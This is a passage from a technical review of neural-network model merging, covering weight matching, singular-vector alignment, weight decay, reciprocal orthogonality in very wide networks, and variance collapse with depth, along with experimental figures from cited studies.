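ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet had better-aligned singular vectors than VGG-11 or ResNet-20, yet they did not merge well. Ito and colleagues found that weight matching cut the distance between two of these networks by 27 per cent, from 174 to 127. At γ = 0.3, R was about 0.5 between the two networks and about 0.9 between the merged model and each original.

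After matching, the merged model classified 40 per cent of the test images correctly, compared with about 76 per cent for the originals and 0.2 per cent for the model merged without matching. Its test loss was 5.2, compared with 1.5 for the originals.

Ito and colleagues attribute the failure to the inputs. In some layers of ResNet-50, the strong input vectors did not have large dot products with the layer's inputs, so the matching aligned directions that the network did not use much. They infer that a wider ResNet-50 would merge, because in the smaller networks the inputs lined up better with the strong directions as width grew, but they did not train one. ResNet-50 is also deeper than ResNet-20, and small errors in each layer may build up over more layers.

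### Changing the rank without changing the width

If the share of strong directions controls how well networks merge, reducing that share without changing the width should lower the barrier. Adjusting the learning rate or weight decay can reduce the share.

Qu and Horvath (2024), in *Vanishing Feature*, trained networks on CIFAR-10 with different training settings, applied weight matching, and measured the barrier in test accuracy. Raising the initial learning rate from 0.01 to 0.1 reduced the barrier by more than 40 per cent for ResNet-20 and for VGG-16 with layer normalisation. Raising weight decay from 0.0001 to 0.0005 reduced it by more than 60 per cent for VGG-16. The settings had a smaller effect on networks averaged without matching.

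The original networks had similar accuracy under all these settings. As a further control, Qu and Horvath took networks trained at the high learning rate and trained them for one more epoch (one pass through the data) at the low rate. After that, their accuracy matched that of networks trained at the low rate from the start, but the barrier was still much lower for the networks that had started at the high rate. The same pattern held for weight decay, so accuracy doesn't explain the effect.

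The learning rate also explains why Ainsworth and colleagues could not match VGG networks trained on MNIST. Qu and Horvath traced this failure to a learning rate of 0.001, and the merged model improved when they raised the rate to 0.1.

Qu and Horvath did not measure rank. Ito and colleagues did when they repeated the test with VGG-11 and ResNet-20, varying the learning rate from 0.0001 to 0.03 and weight decay from 0.00001 to 0.003. They calculated the share of singular values, across all layers, that were at least 0.3 times the largest in the same layer. For example, a layer with the singular values 10, 4, 2 and 1 has a share of 0.5, because only 10 and 4 count.

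This share fell as the learning rate and weight decay increased. The merged model's test loss was lowest when the share was small and the original networks also had low test loss. The VGG-11 experiment had to use 2× width because at 4× the share was already very small under every setting. This suggests that width and training settings can both reduce the share and may partly substitute for each other.

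The experiment changed more than rank, however. Weight decay makes the weights smaller, and a higher learning rate moves networks further from their starting points. Qu and Horvath found that networks whose starting weights had a larger variance had a much higher barrier after matching, and that the difference disappeared at a high learning rate. They suggest that a low learning rate keeps each network near its own random starting weights, so two networks that begin far apart stay far apart. Leftover random weights might also produce many moderately strong directions that differ between seeds, in which case this explanation and the one based on rank would overlap.

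### Effective rank during training

Yunis and colleagues give broader evidence that training lowers rank, using a different measure. They divide each singular value by the sum of all of them and call the entropy of these shares the effective rank. It is low when a few singular values dominate. For the singular values 10 and 1, the shares are 0.91 and 0.09 and the effective rank is 0.30, compared with 0.69 for two equal values.

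The effective rank fell during training in nearly all the weight matrices of the four kinds of network studied. Stronger weight decay lowered it further, though too much made all the weights collapse towards zero. The largest singular values grew fastest, and their singular vectors settled into their final directions earlier than those of the smaller values.

Comparing networks of different widths with this measure requires care. Yunis and colleagues divide the entropy by the number of nonzero singular values to compare layers, but the maximum entropy grows only as the logarithm of that number. For a matrix with equal singular values, the normalised measure therefore falls from 0.012 at 512 singular values to 0.004 at 2,048, even though no direction dominates in either case. The measure is suitable for following one matrix through training, but a lower value in a wider layer does not show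 that the layer uses a smaller share of its directions.

Yunis and colleagues also found that the middle layers of a perceptron trained on CIFAR-10 had a much higher effective rank when the training labels were random. In the perceptrons of Entezari and colleagues, however, random labels raised the barrier only slightly. This is only weak evidence against a general link between rank and the barrier, because Entezari and colleagues averaged the networks without matching them first, and the singular-vector explanation concerns matched networks.

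*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (Yunis, 2026) compared Pythia language models of different sizes. A smaller proportion of singular values grew large in the 2.8-billion-parameter model than in the 410-million-parameter one, but the difference was not very obvious. These models differ in depth as well as width, and Yunis did not merge them.

### Networks that share early training

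Yunis used the copying procedure of Frankle and colleagues to show that copies with enough shared early training to be linearly connected without matching also shared a small number of their strongest singular vectors. Copies that split too early to be connected did not share these vectors. Copies that started from different networks were not connected and did not share these vectors, even when they split at the same time and saw the later examples in the same order.

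If two copies share only a few strong directions, that would explain how they can merge even when their weights are far apart. Averaging shrinks the weak directions they don't share, but this has little effect on the output.

Yunis then added random changes to the weights during training, to disturb the strong directions before they settled. With larger changes, the barrier rose and the agreement between singular vectors disappeared together. This is stronger evidence than a correlation across finished networks, because Yunis intervened on training. But random changes affect the whole network, including the activations that each layer receives, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the strong directions. Width was also fixed, so the experiment does not test whether alignment explains the effect of width.

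### Low barriers without aligned singular vectors

The straight-through estimator, which adjusts the permutation to lower the merged model's loss, connects networks without aligning their singular vectors. Ito and colleagues applied a version based on Sinkhorn's algorithm to the same networks as in the weight-matching experiment. This version replaces the all-or-nothing permutation with a smooth approximation during the search.

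| Network | Loss barrier | Change in distance | R at γ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11, CIFAR-10 | 0.060 | +0.03% | 0.036 |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 0.119 | +0.05% | 0.013 |
| Perceptron, Fashion-MNIST | −0.342 | −2.9% | 0.081 |
| Perceptron, MNIST | −0.037 | −8.9% | 0.211 |

The barriers are similar to those from weight matching, yet R is close to zero in the two convolutional networks. A pair of networks can therefore have a low barrier without aligned singular vectors. Activation matching, by contrast, gave barriers, distances and alignment scores much like those from weight matching.

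The difference between the methods becomes important with three networks. In a test like that of Sharma and colleagues, Ito and colleagues matched B and C separately to A, then measured the loss barrier between B and C. After weight matching, the barrier was 0.14 for VGG-11 and 0.29 for ResNet-20. After the straight-through estimator, it was 2.17 for VGG-11 and 1.69 for ResNet-20, and the merged model lost more than 30 percentage points of accuracy.

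Ito and colleagues explain that weight matching lines up the strong directions of both B and C with those of A, and so with each other. The R score between B and C was clearly above zero, as this predicts. The straight-through estimator finds one low point of the loss between A and B and one between A and C, and the two may differ.

The estimator was less reliable here than the table suggests. In the three-network runs, ResNet-20 pairs that it matched directly had barriers of about 0.45 and lost 14 to 15 percentage points of accuracy. Weight matching's advantage may therefore be partly due to the estimator's poorer search.

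### Evidence of a cause

The formula for what weight matching maximises is exact, and the alignment scores confirm that matching favours strong singular directions in practice. It is less certain that aligning these directions leads to a low barrier. Ito and colleagues proved a bound on how far two layers' outputs can differ when both receive the same input, but the bound covers one layer at a time, so it does not limit how errors build up through a deep network. It also contains no term for width.

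The straight-through estimator results also show that a low barrier does not require aligned singular vectors, and the ResNet-50 results show that aligning the strong vectors does not guarantee a low barrier. Alignment could still explain how weight matching connects VGG-11 and ResNet-20, but it can't explain in general why independently trained networks merge.

The evidence on width itself is correlational. Widening a network lowers the share of strong directions, but it also changes how the network trains and how well it tolerates noise in its weights. The learning rate and weight decay experiments keep the width fixed but change several other properties besides the rank.

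A more direct test would remove the weak directions from matched pairs at several widths before averaging each pair. If the explanation is right, this should barely change the barrier, while disturbing the strong directions by the same total distance should bring it back. One could also widen a network while adjusting weight decay to hold the share of strong directions constant, and see whether the barrier still falls. Ito and colleagues ran neither test.

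## Very wide networks that merge without matching

If two deep networks are wide enough and trained with strong weight decay, we can average their weights without first matching their neurons and keep nearly all of their accuracy. Ito and colleagues showed this in *Do We Really Need Permutations?* with networks 16 and 32 times as wide as the standard versions. They argue that very wide networks barely interfere with each other when averaged, so the merged model carries out both networks' computations side by side, much like an ensemble, which runs several networks separately and averages their scores.

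### Barriers at 16× and 32× width

Ito and colleagues trained perceptrons with three hidden layers on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, and VGG-11 and ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10. At each width they merged three pairs of networks by averaging their weights without reordering the neurons, then recomputed the batch normalisation statistics on the training data. The merged models' test accuracy rose steadily with width until it was close to that of the original networks.

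The table shows the barriers at the largest widths, which were 16× for the perceptrons (8,192 neurons per layer) and VGG-11, and 32× for ResNet-20. Accuracy barriers are in percentage points, and loss barriers are measured after temperature calibration. "Matched" means after weight matching.

| Network | Accuracy barrier, as trained | Accuracy barrier, matched | Loss barrier, as trained | Loss barrier, matched |
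|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptron, MNIST | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.013 | −0.003 |
| Perceptron, Fashion-MNIST | 2.5 | 4.9 | 0.056 | 0.155 |
| VGG-11, CIFAR-10 | 1.3 | 7.0 | 0.066 | 0.177 |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 2.7 | 5.1 | 0.087 | 0.173 |

Matching helped only the MNIST perceptrons. In the other three cases, the matched networks merged worse than the unmatched ones. The results varied a lot between pairs (the 4.9 for Fashion-MNIST has a standard deviation of 4.4), so three merges can't establish that matching does harm, but they give no sign that it helps at these widths. An appendix to the paper describes matching as tending to lower the barrier at every width. That fits the narrower networks, where matching clearly improved the merged models, but it doesn't agree with these figures.

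Ito and colleagues also randomly shuffled the neurons of both networks before averaging them, and the very wide networks still merged well. This result adds little, because training already leaves the neurons in a random order, so the test amounts to merging more pairs of networks.

They describe their work as the first to show that width makes a straight low-loss line more likely, but Entezari and colleagues had already seen this in shallow networks, and Brown and colleagues in ResNet-20. The newer work adds the finding that deep networks can lose so little accuracy this way, and an explanation of why.

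### Why accuracy recovers before the loss

Even at widths where the merged models' accuracy had recovered, their test loss stayed above that of the original networks. Averaging had shrunk the merged models' output scores without changing the predicted labels. Temperature calibration corrects this shrinkage.

Ito and colleagues chose the constant that gave the lowest loss on 20 per cent of the test set, then computed the calibrated loss on the other 80 per cent. With this correction, the loss barrier approached zero as width increased. For wide merged models, the best constant enlarged the scores.

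The constant was fitted on 2,000 test images and evaluated on 8,000 others. Tuning on test images is normally a fault, but fitting a single number this way can hardly have inflated the results. In later experiments, Ito and colleagues avoided the problem by fitting the constant on images held back from the training set. LMC still holds only with temperature calibration, so anyone who needs probabilities as well as labels has to fit the constant first.

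### Layerwise exponentially weighted connectivity

To explain why the average works, Ito and colleagues introduced layerwise exponentially weighted connectivity (LEWC). Suppose the merged model has weights pA + qB, where the shares p and q add up to 1. Two networks have LEWC if, for every choice of shares, layer ℓ of the merged model outputs

p^ℓ × (layer ℓ's output in A) + q^ℓ × (layer ℓ's output in B).

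They proved that in networks without biases, LEWC follows from two conditions. Here h denotes the outputs of one hidden layer, W the weights of the next layer, and z the sums that a layer's neurons receive before ReLU.

- **Weak additivity of ReLU:** ReLU(p z_A + q z_B) = p ReLU(z_A) + q ReLU(z_B). In other words, it makes no difference whether we average before or after ReLU.
- **Reciprocal orthogonality:** W_A h_B = 0 and W_B h_A = 0. Each network's weights send the other network's activations to zero.

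A network with one hidden layer shows how these conditions produce LEWC. Let U be the hidden layer's incoming weights and V its outgoing weights, so that the hidden activations are h = ReLU(Ux) and the output is y = Vh.

1. The merged model's hidden neurons receive (pU_A + qU_B)x, which equals p U_A x + q U_B x.
2. By weak additivity, they output p h_A + q h_B.
3. The output layer multiplies this by pV_A + qV_B, which gives four terms: p² V_A h_A + pq V_A h_B + pq V_B h_A + q² V_B h_B.
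4. Reciprocal orthogonality makes the two middle terms zero. The output is p² y_A + q² y_B.

Each additional layer raises both powers by one. The coefficients p² and q² no longer add up to 1, but this doesn't matter, because multiplying ReLU's input by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number.

A network with four hidden neurons that computes |x| illustrates this. Let A compute |x| with neurons 1 and 2, and let B compute it with neurons 3 and 4, with all weights of the unused neurons set to zero. Both conditions hold because no neuron is active in both networks. The average has incoming weights ½, −½, ½ and −½ and outgoing weights of ½, so it outputs |x|/2, and doubling this gives exactly |x|. With only two neurons, A and its swapped copy averaged to zero, but the extra neurons allow A and B to use different ones.

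With equal shares and L layers, the merged model outputs 2^(1−L) times the mean of the two networks' outputs, so 11 layers shrink the mean output by a factor of 1,024. Unequal shares become more unequal with each layer. At a 60:40 split, the outputs of the two networks are weighted (0.6/0.4)²⁰ to 1 after 20 layers, or about 3,300 to 1, so the merged model is effectively network A. Even a 51:49 split becomes 2.2 to 1 after 20 layers. A deep merged model is therefore an ensemble only near the midpoint of the line between the two networks.

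These figures are for networks without normalisation. Ito and colleagues found that the merged model's outputs did shrink exponentially from layer to layer in the perceptrons, but not in VGG-11 and ResNet-20, presumably because batch normalisation rescales each channel after every convolution. That rescaling should also stop some of the lopsided weighting from building up.

### How well the two conditions hold

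Ito and colleagues tested LEWC at equal shares by comparing each layer's output in the merged model with the mean of the two original outputs. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 if two vectors point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular, whatever their lengths. The similarity rose with width in every layer, and in the widest networks it was close to 1 at the last layer. This result is direct evidence that the merged model produces the ensemble's scores up to a constant. However, the test covers only equal shares, and LEWC is defined for all shares.

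Weak additivity can't hold for all inputs. ReLU adds up exactly when a neuron's two inputs have the same sign, since ReLU(3 + 1) = 3 + 1. With opposite signs it does not: ReLU(3 − 1) is 2, but ReLU(3) + ReLU(−1) is 3. Ito and colleagues worked out how large the error is when the inputs u and v are independent Gaussian random numbers:

- The mean of ReLU(u + v)² is 1.
- The mean of (ReLU(u) + ReLU(v))² is 1 + 1/π.
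- The mean of the product of ReLU(u + v) and ReLU(u) + ReLU(v) is 3/4 + 1/π.

In a very wide layer, the cosine similarity between the two versions is therefore (3/4 + 1/π)/√(1 + 1/π), or about 0.93. They present this as one reason why width helps, but none of the three means depends on width. Widening the layer only brings individual cases closer to 0.93. The number is more useful as a baseline, since two layers with nothing in common would already have a similarity of 0.93. It corresponds to an angle of about 21.5 degrees, and errors of that size could add up to a large one over many layers.

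The wide trained networks scored above 0.93. Ito and colleagues attribute the excess to inactive neurons, which they defined as neurons whose mean squared input was less than a hundredth of the largest in their layer. If a neuron receives 3 in A and −0.01 in B, the merging error is tiny. Most neurons in the wide networks were inactive. As width grew, the inactive share rose and the active neurons of A and B overlapped less.

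The overlap can shrink without coordination between the networks. If 100 of 512 neurons are active in each network, in random positions, about 20 per cent of A's active neurons share a position with an active neuron in B. If 400 of 8,192 are active, only about 5 per cent do, even though each network has four times as many active neurons.

Ito and colleagues attribute the inactive neurons to the low rank of the weight matrices, but they acknowledge that low rank doesn't guarantee inactive neurons. A matrix whose rows are all identical has rank 1, yet all its neurons can be active. Their evidence for the link comes from experiments in which changing the weight decay changed both the rank and the number of inactive neurons.

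The test of reciprocal orthogonality applied network A's weights to network B's activations, then divided the length of the result by the length of what A's weights produce from A's own activations. This ratio fell as width increased in every layer except the input layer, where both networks receive the same image and LEWC does not need orthogonality.

A rough calculation shows why low rank would have this effect. Suppose that B's weight matrix responds equally to k of m input directions and not at all to the rest, and that A's activations point in a random direction. B's weights then respond with about √(k/m) of their full strength. For k = 100, that is 0.44 with 512 neurons and 0.11 with 8,192. Real activations are never negative, so their direction isn't random and the true response is probably larger. Still, the calculation suggests that merging without matching depends on the share of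 directions that are strong. The optimal-transport bound for matched neurons also depended on the number of strong directions.

A competing explanation is that wide networks tolerate changes to their weights, as Brown and colleagues found when they averaged a trained network with a random one. Ito and colleagues tested this by moving A in a random direction by the full distance between A and B. In wide networks the accuracy and loss barely changed, because a change of fixed total size alters each weight less when there are more of them. Ito and colleagues give two reasons why this tolerance does not fully explain merging. The random change left A's hidden outputs nearly intact, whereas comparing A's hidden outputs with B's gave quite different results. Also, if tolerance alone explained merging, the merged models would not need calibration.

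The two explanations are more similar than they sound. Averaging halves A's weights and adds half of B's, which disturb A's activations. Reciprocal orthogonality is the condition that this disturbance has no effect. But tolerance of the disturbance can't by itself explain why the merged model preserves B's output as well as A's.

### The role of weight decay

Widening the networks isn't enough without strong weight decay. Most of the experiments used a weight decay of 0.003. When Ito and colleagues lowered it to 0.0001, the merged VGG-11 and ResNet-20 models had large barriers. LEWC failed in the deeper layers, and neither of the two conditions held. The perceptrons were less affected. One sentence in the appendix gives the opposite trend, with smaller weight decay leading to smaller barriers in wide networks, but it contradicts the main experiment and is probably a mistake.

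A weight decay of 0.003 is high, six times Qu and Horvath's stronger setting of 0.0005. It may also reduce accuracy. Individual ResNet-20 networks trained with it at 16× width reached 91.9 per cent on CIFAR-10, compared with 94.5 per cent in the experiments of Kiss and colleagues. The training recipes differ in other ways too, so this comparison is only suggestive. But it raises the possibility that networks merge easily because their training has pushed them to use less of their capacity.

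The optimiser matters as well. Ito and colleagues repeated the experiments with Sophia, an optimiser that also uses the curvature of the loss. The individual networks performed better, but the barriers were higher. The barriers still fell with width, but they stayed clearly above zero in every case except the MNIST perceptrons. Sophia ran with the settings chosen for the other optimisers, so better settings might remove the difference.

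Adding skip connections or batch normalisation to the perceptrons lowered the barrier but did not substantially change how much each network's weights responded to the other's activations. Something other than reciprocal orthogonality must therefore also affect how well networks merge.

The lack of weight decay is also the best-supported explanation for why the merged VGG-16 and ResNet-18 models of Entezari and colleagues stayed at chance accuracy at every width. In the newer experiments, weakening weight decay was enough to bring back large barriers. Width probably contributed too, because a 16× VGG-11 has at least 1,024 channels in every layer, far more than the deep networks of Entezari and colleagues had. The batch normalisation statistics, the unaltered training images and the extra layers of VGG-16 may also have contributed. Neither study changed these factors one at a time from the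 2021 set-up, so we can't say how much each one mattered.

### Two opposite ways to merge

Weight matching makes the two networks' strongest singular vectors coincide as far as it can. Very wide networks merge as trained because their strongest directions stay apart. Ito and colleagues make this contrast precise with a condition that Zhou and colleagues proposed in 2023 to explain merging after matching:

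(W_A − W_B)(h_A − h_B) = 0.

This condition requires the networks to be close, and it holds whenever their weights are equal. Reciprocal orthogonality can't hold in that case because it requires the networks to be very different. If W_A = W_B and the activations are equal too, then W_A h_B is the same as W_A h_A, which is zero only if the layer does nothing.

| | After weight matching | Very wide, as trained |
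|---|---|---|
| Strong directions of A and B | largely coincide | nearly perpendicular |
| Active neurons | mostly the same ones | mostly different ones |
| Output of a merged layer | weighted average of the two outputs | sum of the two outputs, with weights that shrink with depth |
| Size of the merged weights | similar to the originals | clearly smaller |
| Merged model | one computation that resembles both originals | two computations side by side |

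Measurements support this contrast. Without matching, Zhou and colleagues' condition failed badly in every layer except the input layer. After weight matching, most of the active neurons in the two networks coincided.

The sizes in the table also explain why only one of the two routes needs calibration. Averaging two equal matrices leaves their size unchanged. Averaging two perpendicular matrices of equal size gives a matrix about 0.71 times as large, and each network's activations are then multiplied by that network's own weights at half their original size.

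The contrast may explain why matching made some very wide networks merge worse. Matching aligns the strong directions only partly, so the terms W_A h_B and W_B h_A neither vanish nor match the networks' own terms. It could also explain why Brown and colleagues measured nearly constant agreement between paired neurons, since networks whose strong directions stay separate can merge without their neurons agreeing more as width grows.

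### Permutations that keep the networks apart

If the aim is to stop two networks from interfering, we can choose a permutation for that purpose. Ito and colleagues did this in a follow-up of November 2026, *Permutation-Based Pre-trained Model Merging via Reciprocal Orthogonality*. For each hidden layer, they looked for the reordering P of B's neurons that minimises the average of

‖W_A P h_B‖² + ‖W_B Pᵀ h_A‖²

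over a set of inputs, where ‖ ‖ is the length of a vector. The sum is zero when reciprocal orthogonality holds in that layer. Suppose that A and B both compute |x| with neurons 1 and 2 out of four, but in opposite orders. Weight matching would swap B's two neurons so that they line up with A's, while this method would move them to the idle positions 3 and 4.

Reordering the next layer doesn't change the length of its output, so each layer is a separate problem, unlike in weight matching. But each problem is harder, because P appears twice in each term. This makes it a quadratic assignment problem, which has no known efficient exact method. Ito and colleagues approximate the answer:

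1. Replace the permutation with a grid of non-negative numbers whose rows and columns each add up to 1, so that a neuron can be spread over several positions.
2. Find the permutation that lies most steeply downhill from the current grid. This is an ordinary linear assignment problem.
3. Move part of the way towards it. A simple formula gives the best distance.
4. Repeat until progress stalls, round the grid to the nearest permutation, and compare it with the best permutation met along the way.

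Each round takes time proportional to the cube of the width, so doubling the width makes it take eight times as long. One version of the method computes activations from 1 per cent of the training images, without their labels. The other uses only the weights and treats ReLU as if it passed every input through unchanged.

The table gives test accuracy in per cent at the midpoint, averaged over three pairs. The perceptrons have 512 neurons per layer. The last two columns are for the two versions of the new method.

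| Network | Originals | Plain average | Weight matching | Weights only | Activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptron, MNIST | 97.6 | 93.4 | 97.6 | 96.7 | 97.1 |
| Perceptron, Fashion-MNIST | 87.9 | 72.5 | 82.9 | 85.5 | 85.1 |
| VGG-11 1×, CIFAR-10 | 86.7 | 60.9 | 80.4 | 87.1 | 87.0 |
| ResNet-20 16×, CIFAR-10 | 91.9 | 82.8 | 85.3 | 89.5 | 92.0 |
| VGG-11 2×, CIFAR-100 | 65.6 | 37.9 | 54.2 | 65.0 | 64.6 |
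| ResNet-20 32×, CIFAR-100 | 74.5 | 61.4 | 61.4 | 70.2 | 73.2 |

At standard width, the merged VGG-11 was slightly more accurate than the networks that went into it, as ensembles often are. Even a standard VGG-11 therefore has room for two networks if they are arranged to use different parts of it. Weight matching was better only for the MNIST perceptrons.

The method reduces the width needed for merging, but the networks still have to be wide. The ResNet-20 networks were 16 and 32 times the standard width. All the networks were trained with a strong weight decay of 0.003, so the experiments don't show whether the search would work with weaker weight decay.

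The plain average of the 32× ResNet-20 networks lost 13 percentage points of accuracy on CIFAR-100, although the earlier paper had reported that widening eventually removed the barrier on this dataset. The two studies used the same main training settings, but the later one held back 10 per cent of the training images and kept the version of each network with the lowest loss on them. Either details like these have a large effect on the result, or 32× is not wide enough for ResNet-20 on CIFAR-100.

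Ito and colleagues also examined the sum of the two networks' weights. Each layer of the merged model then outputs the sum of the two original layers' outputs. This suits ResNets, whose skip connections carry a block's input past its weights. Leaving normalisation aside, averaging the weights shrinks the signal that passes through them but not the signal that skips them, while adding them shrinks neither. For one pair of networks in each of the six settings, they mapped the calibrated loss over the triangle with corners at A, the reordered B and the sum of the two. The loss was low throughout the triangle.

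### Networks trained on different data

Unlike weight matching, reciprocal orthogonality does not assume that each neuron in A has a counterpart in B. That assumption is doubtful if one network has learned to recognise digits and the other clothes.

Ito and colleagues tested this with perceptrons trained separately on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, and with VGG-11 and ResNet-20 networks each trained on only five of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. They reordered the neurons of one network in each pair and added the two networks' weights. Classes from the two tasks shared outputs. For example, the first of the five CIFAR-10 outputs represented both the first and the sixth class, so the merged model did not have to distinguish between them.

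The merged ResNet-20 reached 83.3 per cent with the activation-based method, compared with 79.5 per cent for an ensemble of the two original networks and 65.3 per cent for MuDSC-Align, which matches neurons by both weights and activations. In the other settings, the activation-based method scored slightly below the ensemble and well above every other merging method. For the perceptrons, the cosine similarity between the merged model's scores and the ensemble's was above 0.99. Weight matching did worse than plain averaging in every setting, as we would expect if it forced unrelated neurons together.

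The new method also had lower test loss than the other methods, but this is weaker evidence than the accuracy figures. The other methods averaged the weights while the new method added them, and the experiment used no calibration, so part of the difference in loss may come from the size of the scores.

*Low-rank bias, weight decay, and model merging in neural networks* (Kuzborskij and Abbasi Yadkori, 2025) gives a theoretical reason why summing the weights of networks trained on different data can work. In a network with one hidden ReLU layer and fixed output weights, each training step adds multiples of the training inputs to the hidden neurons' weights, and weight decay shrinks the existing weights. After many steps, the weights consist of a shrunken remnant of the random starting weights plus a combination of training inputs. If an input from another task is perpendicular to all of those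 training inputs, the layer's response to it depends only on the remnant.

Let η be the step size, d the weight decay, and ε the largest dot product between inputs from the two tasks, with all inputs scaled to length 1. After t steps, the response of one network's hidden layer to an input from the other task is at most

(1 − ηd)^t × (the response at the start) + ε/d.

Kuzborskij and Abbasi Yadkori trained deeper networks with a step size of 1 and a weight decay of 0.0001 for 100,000 steps. With these values, the first term shrinks by a factor of about 22,000. The second term is 10,000ε, so the bound is useful only if the two sets of inputs are almost exactly perpendicular. For deep ReLU networks, they proved that summing works at every layer when the inputs are exactly perpendicular and training has converged, under two further technical assumptions.

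They also proved that weight decay lowers rank. In a deep network without ReLU, full training with weight decay leaves every hidden weight matrix with rank 1. In a broader class of networks, stronger weight decay raises a lower bound on how much the largest singular value dominates each matrix, averaged over the layers. This supports Ito and colleagues' emphasis on weight decay. But none of the bounds includes the width, so they don't explain why wider networks merge more easily.

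The networks had 100 inputs and hidden layers of 1,000 and 100 neurons. Summing two networks trained on perpendicular inputs gave nearly the same training loss as the originals on both tasks, unless the weight decay was too weak. Summing two networks trained on the same task gave poor results. These hidden layers may be too narrow, which would explain the apparent conflict with the results of Ito and colleagues, whose wide networks also shared a task. Kuzborskij and Abbasi Yadkori also describe the labels in the failing case as different, and if two networks learned different labels for the same inputs, no single network could fit both.

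### Neurons that take the same role in every run

Merging without matching can also work because the neurons are already matched when training ends. Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Structural Symmetries*, studied modified networks in which each weight matrix is the sum of a fixed part and a trainable part. The fixed weights are random but identical in every run. If they are large compared with the trainable ones, they distinguish each neuron from the others, and training tends to give it the same role whatever the seed.

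Perceptrons of this kind merged well on MNIST without matching, and ResNets merged to some degree on CIFAR-10. When Bürgin and colleagues set the fixed weights to zero, so that neurons differed only in which inputs were missing, the perceptrons had a high barrier, like standard perceptrons. Matching lowered the barrier for both kinds of perceptron. The missing inputs removed the exact permutation symmetry, but a neuron could still recover the lost information from other, correlated inputs and take over another neuron's role.

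Greater width makes this kind of merging harder. Bürgin and colleagues measured how much larger the trainable weights must become for two neurons to exchange roles, and found that the increase depends on how far apart the neurons' fixed weights are. In a layer of m neurons whose inputs vary in k directions, the guaranteed smallest gap shrinks as m^(−2/k). Going from 64 to 1,024 neurons makes it 16 times smaller when k = 2, but only about 16 per cent smaller when k = 32. Crowding helps matching because every neuron has a close counterpart, but it also makes neurons less distinct, and this method depends on telling them apart.

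They tested the effect of k on artificial data, using 64-neuron layers and two pairs of networks for each value of k. The merged model's training accuracy was 46 percentage points below that of the original networks for k = 2, 16 points below for k = 8 and 6 points below for k = 32. The large fixed weights also limit what the neurons can learn, and Bürgin and colleagues proved that two-layer ReLU networks whose trainable weights stay small cannot approximate certain functions well.

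## How depth limits the effect of width

Networks become harder to merge as they get deeper, and extra width only partly makes up for this. Averaging damages the signal a little at each layer, and every later layer works on the damaged signal, so an amount of damage per layer that hardly matters in a two-layer network can ruin a twenty-layer one.

### Barriers at a fixed width

Entezari and colleagues varied depth in the same study as width, again averaging the networks as trained, without matching. They tested:

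- perceptrons with 1, 2, 4 or 8 hidden layers of 1,024 neurons
- plain convolutional networks with 2, 4, 6 or 8 layers of 1,024 channels
- VGG networks with 11, 13, 16 or 19 layers
- ResNets with 18, 34 or 50 layers

In the perceptrons and plain convolutional networks, the barrier rose quickly with the first few added layers and then levelled off. The VGG and ResNet barriers were high at every depth, and ResNet-50's was no higher than ResNet-18's. Entezari and colleagues suggest that deeper networks have a less smooth loss landscape.

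A simpler explanation for the levelling off is that the error barrier can't rise further once a merged model guesses at random. With one hidden layer, the perceptron's barrier was already 0.80 on CIFAR-100 but only 0.02 on MNIST, so adding layers could raise it much more on MNIST. The sweep therefore shows that the first few layers strongly affect the barrier on easy data, but it can't show whether a 50-layer network is harder to merge than an 18-layer one, because both merged models were already at chance.

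### Variance collapse

Depth still makes networks harder to merge after their neurons are matched. Jordan and colleagues trained perceptrons with 2 to 50 hidden layers on MNIST and matched the neurons of each pair of networks by the correlation between their outputs, a method closely related to activation matching. The merged models stayed above 90 per cent accuracy only up to six layers.

To find out why, Jordan and colleagues measured how much each neuron's output varied from one image to the next. For each layer, they summed these variances in the merged model and divided by the average sum for the two original networks. In a merged 35-layer perceptron, this ratio fell to nearly zero by the last layer, so the last layers produced almost the same output for every image. In merged VGG networks on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-50 on ImageNet, it fell by more than a factor of ten by the final layers.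 They call this variance collapse.

The first layer shows how it starts. Both networks receive the same image, so a merged neuron in that layer receives exactly the average of what the two paired neurons receive, (X₁ + X₂)/2. Suppose that X₁ and X₂ have the same variance σ² over the images and a correlation of r. Then

Var((X₁ + X₂)/2) = (σ² + σ² + 2rσ²)/4 = σ² × (1 + r)/2.

The merged neuron keeps all of the variance only if the correlation r between the matched neurons is 1. At r = 0.4, a typical value, it keeps 70 per cent of the variance, or 84 per cent of the standard deviation. If every later layer loses the same share, the losses compound. A network that keeps 90 per cent of the standard deviation at each layer has about 12 per cent left after 20 layers (0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12).

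| Correlation r | Variance kept per layer | Standard deviation kept per layer | Standard deviation left after 10 layers | After 20 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 71% | 3% | 0.1% |
| 0.4 | 70% | 84% | 17% | 3% |
| 0.62 | 81% | 90% | 35% | 12% |
| 0.8 | 90% | 95% | 59% | 35% |
| 0.95 | 97.5% | 99% | 88% | 78% |

Beyond the first layer, the rule is only a guide. A deeper merged neuron receives inputs that merging in earlier layers has already changed, and Jordan and colleagues say they can't extend the calculation rigorously. But their measurements show the variance falling further with each layer, as the rule predicts.

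Width should slow the collapse by raising r. In the theorems for two-layer networks, paired neurons become nearly identical as the layers widen, so r approaches 1. Raising r from 0.4 to 0.95 would leave a 20-layer network with 78 per cent of its standard deviation instead of 3 per cent. It is less clear that r rises this way in real deep networks, because Brown and colleagues found that the agreement between paired neurons in ResNet-20 hardly changed with width. If r does not rise with width, wide networks must merge better for some other reason.

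### Restoring the variance

Jordan and colleagues' remedy, REPAIR, rescales each channel of the merged model so that its output varies as much as it did in the original networks. It works as follows:

1. Run about 5,000 training images through A and the reordered B, and record the mean and standard deviation of each channel.
2. For each channel, set a target mean and a target standard deviation by averaging the two networks' values.
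3. Run the images through the merged model and measure what each channel produces there.
4. Rescale and shift each channel to hit its targets, then fold this correction into the weights and biases of the layer before, so that the merged model keeps its original shape.

A version that needs less compute skips step 3 and calculates the correction from the original networks alone. At the midpoint, with r = 0.4, it multiplies each neuron's input by 1/√0.7, or about 1.2. With this correction, the merged deep perceptrons stayed above 90 per cent accuracy up to 27 layers, but ResNet-50 on ImageNet needed the full procedure.

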